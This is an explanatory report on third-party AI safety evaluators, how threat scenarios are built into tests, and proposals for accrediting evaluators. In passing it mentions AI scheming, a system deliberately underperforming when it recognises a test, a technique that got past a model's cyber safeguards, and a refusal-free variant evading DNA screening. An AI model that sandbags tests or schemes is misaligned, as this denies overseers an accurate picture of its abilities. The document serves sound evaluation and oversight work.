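# Accrediting third-party AI safety evaluators and reviewing the threat scenarios they test

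## Third-party evaluators, threat scenarios and accreditation

In third-party AI evaluation, organisations outside the companies that build AI models test those models and assess the companies' safety practices. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Evaluators mainly look for dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that would materially help someone cause severe harm, such as running a cyberattack unaided or guiding the production of a pathogen. Developers also run such tests themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outside evaluators can add to this internal testing by confirming that it was sound, trying different methods on the same question, or supplying expertise that the company lacks.

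There are only a few dozen third-party AI safety evaluators worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for legislation on independent assessors. He gave the figure in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a news report from late September 2026.

### Who the evaluators are

The private evaluators tend to specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, builds sets of tasks that measure how much work a model can do on its own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models for knowledge and skills relevant to biological weapons, and Irregular, a security company, tests their hacking ability. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit research lab Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator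 Forum, an industry group. The forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work, often before a model's release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) credits their pre-release tests with finding problems that developers then fixed. That paper both surveys the field and proposes reforms to it, and its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, says that a state body can also draw on national-security expertise and information that private testers lack.

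The two government institutes, the AI Security Institute and CAISI, also advise other testers. Both belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued guidance in July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The AI Security Institute presents these practices as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators. CAISI (2026) had already released its own draft practices for automated benchmark tests and invited public comment.

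### What an engagement looks like

An engagement starts with a contract, usually a one-off. Brundage and colleagues found that the terms are mostly confidential, and that developers substantially influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the evaluator may publish. Developers take part voluntarily, and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access, meaning that they send prompts and read the replies as any customer does, while a few get early versions with some of the protections off. The AI Security Institute asks for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers and for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It wants this version because when a model refuses a task, the tester does not learn whether the model could have done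 it.

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a fair example of how third-party testing is done. The team had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It ran question-and-answer tests, including a 322-question virology test on which the model scored 52%, better than every human specialist who had taken it (though specialists often answer only a subset of the questions). It also gave the model multi-step tasks with software tools, such as designing DNA fragments that a screening system would miss. Three biologists then spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. SecureBio reported that it had not systematically tried to break the safeguards, so it could not say how they would hold up against a determined user.

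SecureBio shows the developer its report before publishing it. The developer may flag confidential business information for removal but cannot remove poor results. SecureBio also discloses whether anyone paid for the work.

These terms follow AEF-1, but enough time for testing is harder to secure. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, the company and SecureBio agreed on five business days. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The AI Security Institute's early plans allowed a few days for automated tests alone, one to two weeks with checking and reporting included, and several weeks for thorough probing by specialists. By that measure, four days is enough for little more than a set of automated tests.

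### Threat models, threat scenarios and evaluations

Testers have to decide what to test for, and here the field borrows its vocabulary from security work. A burglary illustrates it well enough.

A householder's *threat model* describes who might break in, by what route, and what stands in the way. For example, opportunists might get in through ground-floor doors and windows while the house is empty, with locks and neighbours as the obstacles. A *threat scenario* is one specific case, such as a lone, inexperienced burglar who tries the kitchen window with a screwdriver on a weekday afternoon and has ten minutes before the neighbour comes home. An *evaluation* tests that scenario. The householder gives a screwdriver to a volunteer who has never broken into anything and sees whether the volunteer can open the window within ten minutes. If other volunteers, who have watched a video about window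 locks, get in more often or with less effort, the difference is the video's *uplift*.

These terms apply directly to AI. A threat model is a general account of who or what could cause harm with AI, by what route, and against what obstacles. The "what" can be a model acting without a human attacker. A threat scenario specifies a kind of actor, a target, a sequence of steps and a set of assumptions. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or the fall in cost, from using the model. Evaluation is a broad term in this field, and Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them.

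A test score is of little use for judging safety without a threat model. The AI Security Institute concluded early on that it could not assess risk from evaluation results without first mapping how a capability, such as skill at a certain kind of coding, might lead to real harm. Outsiders can seldom check such threat models. Brundage and colleagues report that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive ones, and some of the reasons for secrecy are good, since a detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe is itself dangerous.

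### What an outsider can check

A third-party evaluator may check what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether the company follows its own safety framework. Tests of capabilities and safeguards depend on threat scenarios, but checks of the company's compliance mostly do not.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these challenges, Astra produced an exploit that ran code inside a common browser. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, and notes that an attacker facing an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to get past it. How alarming the result is therefore depends on the attacker and the target, which an evaluator specifies in a threat scenario. Scenarios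 also matter in tests of a model's behaviour, such as whether it lies or exceeds its instructions, because the tester has to invent a situation in which the model might misbehave, and the choice of situation affects what the test finds.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop users from getting at a dangerous capability, chiefly trained refusals and filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much a model's results can differ with and without them. A variant without refusals reliably found a way to design DNA sequences that evaded a commercial screening algorithm, though the method was inconvenient in practice. The version meant for launch refused the task outright. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after the model's limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of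 the safe ones.

Whether 66% is good enough depends on who is prompting the model and how hard they try. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to focus on sophisticated adversaries when a model is available only to a limited group, and to also consider what unskilled people could achieve through persistence when it is available to everyone.

*Company practice.* A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it will test for and what protections it will add if a model crosses a threshold. A reviewer checks compliance by reading documents, inspecting records and interviewing staff, and may never use the model itself. Brundage and colleagues found little outside assessment of how companies govern risk. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the earliest audits of the kind they propose.

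A reviewer can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without judging whether those were the right tests. Reviewers consider threat scenarios only if they also check whether the company's risk assessment covers the relevant threats, as in the Frontier Model Forum's "holistic review".

### Registration, accreditation, certification and licensing

Proposals for official recognition of evaluators use four terms that are easy to confuse. *Registration* puts an organisation on an official list once it has supplied the required information, with little or no test of its competence. *Accreditation* is an authorised body's formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. *Certification* is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets stated requirements. *Licensing* is government permission to do a kind of work,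 which the government can refuse or withdraw.

In practice, people use "accreditation" more loosely than this. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the UK communications regulator, found that the word can mean checking a product against criteria or checking the competence of whoever does the checking. British online-safety law uses it in the first sense, so "accredited technology" is software that has met a minimum standard of accuracy. People who propose to accredit AI evaluators mean a finding about the evaluator, which does not make any model safe.

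Older industries join these pieces into a chain. A kettle manufacturer sends a sample to a laboratory, which measures whether the handle gets hot enough to burn. Buyers can trust the measurement because an accreditation body, which in Britain is UKAS, has examined the laboratory. A certification body, which UKAS may also have accredited, can then rely on the laboratory's report when it issues a certificate for the kettle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standards for each kind of body:

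- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditation bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, whose work often rests on professional judgement.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.

An organisation that runs a fixed set of questions on a model is much like a testing laboratory, while one that judges a company's safety argument is probably closer to an inspection body. The top and bottom of the chain are less developed in AI. The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that accreditation standards for AI assessors were still at an early stage, and the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

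### A fit evaluator and a fit scenario

A laboratory that tests kettles works to a product standard that specifies what to measure and how hot is too hot, so its accreditor only has to check whether it measures well. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent of that standard, and most of them choose or negotiate their own tests. This leaves open who decides whether an evaluator is fit to do the work and who decides whether a threat scenario is fit to test.

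A competent evaluator can still test the wrong threat scenario. For example, excellent virologists might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon by giving it several hundred questions about how pathogens behave. Even if the questions were accurate and the marking flawless, the scenario would still rest on the assumption that a novice fails for lack of textbook knowledge, when the real obstacle may be getting a laboratory procedure to work. If so, a high score would cause needless alarm, and a model that is poor at theory but good at troubleshooting would be judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns against tests of bioweapon capability that merely reflect general microbiology.

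Suppose a second laboratory chooses the right scenario and tests whether the model can help a beginner find out why a cell culture keeps dying. Its staff, however, write the prompts in specialist language, although the AI Security Institute recommends prompts that simulate the inexperience of the person in the scenario. They also leave the safety filters on, score each refusal as a failure, and report that the model lacks the capability. Accreditation might well catch these errors, because they are errors of competence. It would not have caught the virologists' mistake unless the accreditor also examined their choice of scenario.

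Both decisions became pressing in September 2026. After a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from inside the company. On 29 September, the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR that they and the companies still had no standards for working together.

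There are three views on how to fill the gap. The first is that companies and evaluators should set the rules themselves. The second is that governments should license private evaluators, an approach California law has partly adopted. The third is mainly about the tests rather than the evaluators, and is that a public authority should set the threat scenarios or approve them before anyone uses them.

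## How a threat scenario is built and turned into a test

Analysts build a threat scenario by starting from a severe outcome and working backwards until they reach something they can measure in a model. Two industry reports from the Frontier Model Forum describe how the large developers do this. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in general, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies the approach to hacking. Analysts make seven decisions: the outcome, the actor, the steps, the bottleneck, the capability that would remove it, the task that stands in for that capability, and the score that counts as alarming. All seven are judgements, and an early mistake carries through to the final score.

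### From a severe outcome to a bottleneck

Developers usually begin with the worst outcomes they consider plausible, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking for them in past disasters like NotPetya, the malware that spread through company networks around the world in 2017, and in surveys and workshops with security specialists. In a smaller, invented example, extortionists lock the files of a mid-sized manufacturer and its factory shuts down for a month.

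Next, the analyst describes the actor, including how skilled the attackers are, what tools and money they have, and what they want. Cyber researchers often use a five-point scale from RAND, an American research institute, that runs from OC1, an amateur's attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The extortionists in the invented case are a small criminal gang with some experience, but nobody in it specialises in taking over company networks.

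No evaluator can test every combination of attacker, target and method. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, count 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed these to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably.

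These filters are reasonable, but a preference for common attacks could exclude one that nobody could carry out before AI. Analysts following the methodology paper therefore also look for novel scenarios. If analysts test only the scenarios where they expect AI to matter, they are unlikely to discover that it also matters in others.

The analyst then lists, in order, the steps the attackers have to take. The gang has to get into the manufacturer's network, gain administrator control of it, reach the backups, and lock the files before anyone intervenes. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain, and they often draw the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 broad tactics.

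It isn't obvious how finely to divide the steps. According to Murray and colleagues, small steps are easier to estimate and easier to match with a test, since most tests measure something narrow. But experts may each picture a different way to complete a small step, and their combined estimates may then not describe a coherent attack. An expert who judges a larger step as a whole also implicitly accounts for ways to complete it that a detailed list would miss.

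A bottleneck is a step that stops most attackers. The Frontier Model Forum relies on specialists to identify it from historical precedent. Murray and colleagues summarise a more mechanical rule from Google DeepMind researchers, under which any step that takes at least 10% of the attack's total estimated resources is a bottleneck, and the evaluator measures how far AI reduces the resources that step needs. Murray's team prefers to use the likelihood of success, which it thinks applies more widely. The two rules can identify different steps, because a slow but reliable step is a bottleneck by resources but not by likelihood. In the invented case, the gang usually gets into the network but then usually fails to gain an administrator's control, so the experts name that second step as the bottleneck.

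### How the assumed actor decides the result

Some evaluators put numbers on a scenario at this point. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 paper on risk modelling, takes from cybersecurity the lesson that a coherent scenario has to come first. Given one, the arithmetic is simple. If the attack fails whenever any step fails, its chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps:

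*P*(attack) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2 | step 1) × *P*(step 3 | steps 1–2) × *P*(step 4 | steps 1–3)

The vertical bar means "given". Each chance after the first covers only the attempts in which the attackers completed the earlier steps. If the gang gets into the network 80% of the time and, once inside, gains control 30% of the time, the right figure for the second step is 0.3. An analyst who counted all attempts would put it at 0.24 and so count the failures at the first step twice.

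The rest of the invented figures are in this table.

| Step | Gang alone | Gang with the model | More skilled gang, with or without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain an administrator's control | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reach the backups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lock the files in time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Whole attack** | **6%** | **12%** | **12%** |

The model doubles the gang's chance of success, from 6% to 12%, by raising its chance of completing one step from 30% to 60%. If the gang already included someone who could complete that step 60% of the time, the same model, with the same test scores, would not improve the gang's chance of success. The evaluator's finding therefore depends on one line in the scenario about who the attackers are. If the report describes them only as "criminals", readers can't tell which result applies.

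The figures also show that removing a bottleneck helps the gang only up to a point. A model that made the second step certain would raise the whole attack's chance of success to 20%, and the gang would then mostly fail at the last two steps. An evaluator who kept testing for help with the second step would be testing a step that no longer limits the attack.

Murray and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying an attack's chance of success by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from each success. Even if the model made the more skilled gang's attacks no more likely to succeed, the gang could do twice the harm if the model saved it enough time to attack twice as many factories. In the study's nine cyber scenarios, all four factors contributed to the estimated increase in risk, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

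The formula assumes that each step either succeeds or fails and that an attack needs every step to succeed, whereas real attackers improvise and sometimes manage with only part of what they wanted. Murray and colleagues accept these simplifications to keep the number of estimates manageable, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. Specialists are still discussing the approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop paper, describes it alongside a separate method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

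### From the bottleneck to a threshold

The bottleneck the experts name determines which capability to test. In the invented case, that capability is gaining an administrator's control of a company network from an ordinary foothold inside it. Testers can't break into a real manufacturer to measure this, and law and safety rule out performing the real task in biology altogether. They instead use a proxy task, a safer exercise that should require the same abilities. In this case, the task might be to take control of a practice network with the same kinds of weakness.

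The proxy's usefulness depends on which bottleneck evaluators choose to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of testing whether a model can think up new biological threats. A model that fails this test may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

Testers also have to draw out the best performance the assumed actor could get from the model, a process called *elicitation*. A well-funded group could remove a model's refusals, so testers need the helpful-only version for that scenario. An unskilled attacker would depend on tools and tricks that anyone can find. The Frontier Model Forum recommends adding a safety margin to the results, because users often find better ways to prompt and equip a model within months of its release.

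The last decision is which score should cause alarm. In biology, developers sometimes use the performance of human experts as the benchmark. If a novice with the model does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, they conclude that the bottleneck still holds. This assumes that people well below expert level aren't dangerous, which is a claim about the threat that the test can't verify.

Murray and colleagues tried to replace such rules with estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They then asked nine cybersecurity experts questions of the form "if a model could solve tasks up to this difficulty, how likely would the attackers be to manage this step?" The experts answered, discussed their answers and answered again.

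The exercise shows that the link between a test score and harm is still loose. The team had no suitable test for some steps, such as deceiving employees, so it had to link them to the hacking tasks. Language models playing the part of experts roughly matched the human experts' estimates of the chances of individual steps. But the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

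Companies' safety frameworks state their thresholds in words, and most base them on capabilities because the computing power used in training is a crude guide to danger and the risk itself is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 comparison shows that the wording varies considerably. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's "high" level concerns people of low to medium skill. OpenAI's "critical" level can apply without a human attacker, and one of Meta's thresholds specifies the target, a well-protected corporate network, but not the attacker.

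The same evidence could therefore put a model over one company's threshold but not another's. Several frameworks also require the help to be "significant" or "meaningful", and the forum concedes that companies haven't agreed on a definition of either word. In the invented case, they might well disagree about whether a rise from 6% to 12% qualifies.

### Question sets, agent tasks and simulations

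Tests differ in how much of the scenario they reproduce. *Question sets* reproduce the least. They measure what a model knows. A computer can usually mark the answers, and the results are easy to compare between models. Developers use them for what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, which takes days. If a new model scores below one that the company has already judged safe, it may need no further testing.

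The comparison is useful for ruling out weak models but much less useful for the strongest ones, because no safe predecessor has similar scores. Question sets also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the maximum. Some questions are flawed, and a model may have seen the questions in training.

In *agent tasks*, testers give the model tools and ask it to do something. In cybersecurity, the usual format is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This is closer to the gang's second step than any question about networks. It is still easier than a real attack in one respect, because the model knows that there is a flaw and what it is looking for. Testers also equip models differently, so scores from different companies may not be comparable.

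A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must carry out several steps in a row. It can show whether a model that manages each step separately can also link them together. But ranges often have no defenders, which in the invented case would leave the first three steps fairly realistic and make the fourth, locking the files before anyone intervenes, look much too easy.

In *red-teaming*, specialists probe the model however they see fit, as SecureBio's three biologists did with GPT-5.5. They may notice something no fixed test would have covered, but another team would probably ask different questions and might reach a different conclusion.

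Developers combine these methods in a *bottleneck assessment*, which tests whether the model can do the specific task that experts think holds attackers back. If the model clearly can't, the developer can argue that the scenario remains out of reach. This argument fails if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, or if attackers use a second model that can do what the first one can't. The assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks.

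A *threat simulation* covers a long stretch of the scenario, so it depends less on that choice. For misuse by people, it is usually a controlled trial, which measures uplift directly by comparing participants who have the model with others who don't. The Frontier Model Forum considers this the most realistic kind of test, but so expensive that running one periodically may make more sense than running one for every new model.

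### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The clearest public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

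The trial was built around a scenario in which a novice acts without expert help, so participants received goals but no instructions and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to groups. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The trial's two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. One of the paper's senior authors works at METR.

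Three of the five tasks formed the core of the workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show whether the models helped or hindered.

Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. They also pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI modestly reducing that chance or more than doubling it.

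The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The gang's rise from 6% to 12% in the invented cyber case is about that large, so a trial like this one would probably have missed it.

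The trial counts against treating high scores on question sets as a measure of what a novice can achieve, though it does not show that the models were harmless. Models of that generation already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write those questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, while novices may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

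The trial also tested the experts' predictions about which tasks would be hard. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Two other tasks proved much harder than expected. An evaluator who had relied on the experts' predictions would have spent part of the effort on the wrong step.

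The result may not apply to real attackers or to newer models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, a step that would stop many real attackers. But a determined attacker might learn to use the models better than these participants did, 40% of whom never showed a model a picture of their work. Most of the models were available by June 2025, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended, so the result is weak evidence about models released in 2026. The researchers also caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

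### What has to be true for a test to show safety

Every stage of this process adds an assumption, and most published results leave many of these assumptions unstated. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators shouldn't accept a safety claim based on evaluations unless the developer states and defends these assumptions. Both were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI.

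They argue that when a model fails a test, a developer can infer that it is probably safe in that respect only if three conditions hold. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats, chosen proxy tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and drawn out the model's full ability. The second condition is not met if, for example, the model can't break into the practice network but can write a message that persuades an administrator to hand over a password. The gang would still get control, and the test would have missed the threat.

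The follow-up paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example of poor elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several. Test results therefore show the minimum a model can do, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

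Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model, which requires further assumptions. The usual plan is to watch for *precursor capabilities*, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model might write simple attack programs before it could run a whole attack. The plan works if the precursor comes first and the gap is long enough for someone to test the model and react. Barnett and Thiergart describe how it can fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the two capabilities may emerge together because the same improvement produces both. A research breakthrough could also bypass the expected order.

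They are less pessimistic about misuse by people than about AI systems that act on their own. With misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, and access to versions that don't refuse requests gives evaluators an advantage unless someone steals the model. A system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human has thought to test, or deliberately perform badly when it recognises a test.

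Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, except where publication would help attackers, and want outside experts to review them. They also want development to stop if the experts find the justification inadequate. This last demand is much harder to accept than the others because, as Barnett and Thiergart say, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially those about future models. A strict version of the rule would therefore halt frontier development whatever the tests showed. Some readers will think that is right, but those who don't can still ask for the written assumptions, which would help a regulator judge how far to rely on a reassuring result.

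Developers would probably reply that they don't rely on any single test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging cyber thresholds on several kinds of evidence together. Using several kinds of evidence helps when one test is a weak proxy, since a dangerous model is less likely to fail five different tasks than one, but it doesn't help if all five come from the same incomplete list of threats.

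A reviewer who wanted to check a scenario, and the test built on it, would need the following in writing:

- Which scenarios the analysts considered, which they dropped, and why.
- Who the attacker is, including skill, money, time, and access to other people and other models. If the scenario has no human attacker, what the AI system can reach and do on its own.
- What the target is and how well it is defended.
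- Why every listed step is necessary, and whether there is another route to the same outcome.
- How likely each step is to succeed without the model, and whether "without" still allows a search engine or an older model.
- Which step is the bottleneck, and what evidence supports that choice.
- Why a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one.
- Which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, and how hard they tried to get the best out of it.
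- What score would change a decision, and whether the testers fixed it before they saw the results.
- For claims about future models, which capability should appear first and how often someone will check for it.
- What the test left out, and when its result should expire.

Most of these take little effort to write down, although some would have to stay confidential. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to model their risks, so many will already have part of the material. Fixing the score in advance is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this guards against changing the criteria after seeing the results, but also that testers in such a young field often discover a design's flaws only when they use it. A dated record of any changes would address most of that concern.

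Written assumptions are useful only if reviewers can spot the bad ones. To test this, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities in one of their scenarios, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved a single reviewer in a field with plenty of past incidents to compare against. A reviewer of a bioweapons scenario would have far fewer. The test also didn't show whether reviewers would notice a missing scenario, because the false figures were on the page.

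## The view that companies and evaluators should set the rules themselves

Developers and evaluators already settle most of these questions between themselves, contract by contract, and many want to keep doing so under better rules. Developers generally want to choose their own assessors and agree the scenarios with them. Evaluators would rather have a professional standard that applies to every engagement. An early proposal, from 2023, was for a single international consortium of developers and evaluators. Today's voluntary rules come from two separate bodies, the developers' Frontier Model Forum and the evaluators' AI Evaluator Forum. The two sets of rules differ most on how much outsiders may see.

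### Developers choose their assessors

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described how its members approach assessment. A developer first tests the model's capabilities, then assesses its own safeguards, and may bring in outsiders at either stage. The developer decides when to involve them and how deep their assessment should go, based on how risky the model seems, how it will be released and how well qualified the assessor is. The Forum thinks outsiders are most useful when a model is near or past a dangerous threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the company lacks the expertise. For a model far below the threshold, a limited check of the company's own work may be enough.

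Most evidence of how far a model is from a threshold comes from the company's own testing, so if the company underestimates a model, outsiders are also less likely to test it thoroughly.

The Forum's members look for assessors with independent judgement, relevant expertise, a rigorous and well-documented method, and security good enough to protect an unreleased model. The Forum also says developers should hand over "only the minimum information necessary". It has some reason to be selective, because outsiders' methods vary in quality and few people are skilled both at drawing out a model's abilities and in a field such as virology.

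An assessor's influence over the threat scenarios depends on the type of assessment. An assessor who repeats the company's tests to check the results takes the company's scenarios as given. A reviewer of the company's methods can ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or only to solve puzzles, and can recommend extra scenarios to fill gaps, but works within the company's framework. In an open-ended assessment, outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research use their own methods. Specialists a company hires for their knowledge may even help write its threat models.

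The main argument for giving developers this much control is that they know the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives some evidence that this knowledge matters. A model's score on a long task depends heavily on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry when something fails. GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking exercises if the harness condenses the earlier steps so that the model can still use them. An outsider who didn't know this would underestimate the model. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool.

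Developers also have a safety reason to help set the terms. Evaluators sometimes ask for internet access or weakened safeguards, and a capable model with both could damage systems unrelated to the test. After incidents in third-party cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, how it judges such requests, and what should make a tester stop.

But a developer that helps to set up the test can also influence the result. OpenAI wants tests of safeguards to match a defined attacker, and warns that testers who allow the attacker too large a budget may exaggerate a problem. This is sensible, but a company's safeguards also look stronger if the assumed attacker has little money and gives up early. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. Its specialists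 found one technique that got past the safeguards across those requests, so OpenAI's selection did not prevent a bad result. If the safeguards had held, readers would have had to trust that OpenAI had picked hard enough requests.

The industry would like official standards to build on its current practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to the US standards agency's plans for AI testing, asks for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. This guidance would describe practices that have already emerged, many of which the Forum had just documented in its own reports. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise presents the company's testing with the British and American institutes as a foundation for future standards. Standards made this way would probably be workable, since companies would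 already be following much of them, but they would also tend to have the same gaps as current practice.

### A professional standard for evaluators

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The parties decide what counts as sufficient, and the paper proposes three levels of access to make that discussion easier. At the lowest, the evaluator has black-box access and very little information about the model. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial documentation. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect everything and retrain the model.

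Evaluators often get well under AEF-1's guideline of at least 20 business days. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A common standard could help, if only because the parties would spend less time negotiating terms.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. SecureBio applies similar principles in its own rules: it states which versions of a model it could use for each test, says publicly when its access was too limited to judge something, and refuses funding that depends on the results. Apollo Research also sets its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), although it argues there that evaluators should be fairly paid. Whether such rules do enough about conflicts of interest is a separate dispute.

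These provisions cover the conditions of a test. They leave its subject to the evaluator and the developer.

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after several company leaders had publicly supported letting evaluators work inside their companies. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all signing in a personal capacity.

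The signatories' first condition is that evaluators be independent. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. By that standard, Accenture would be a suitable evaluator for Anthropic only if the two had no other significant business together. The signatories also want each company to bring in several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks, and to let them disagree openly with one another or with the company's staff.

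The other conditions concern what evaluators can see and report. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, including to its systems, offices and private conversations with staff, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other outsiders. This is far more access than the Frontier Model Forum's minimum. Evaluators should be able to go directly to the board and to publish their findings after a time-limited process in which the company can remove sensitive material but not criticism. They should also be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if the company dislikes the result.

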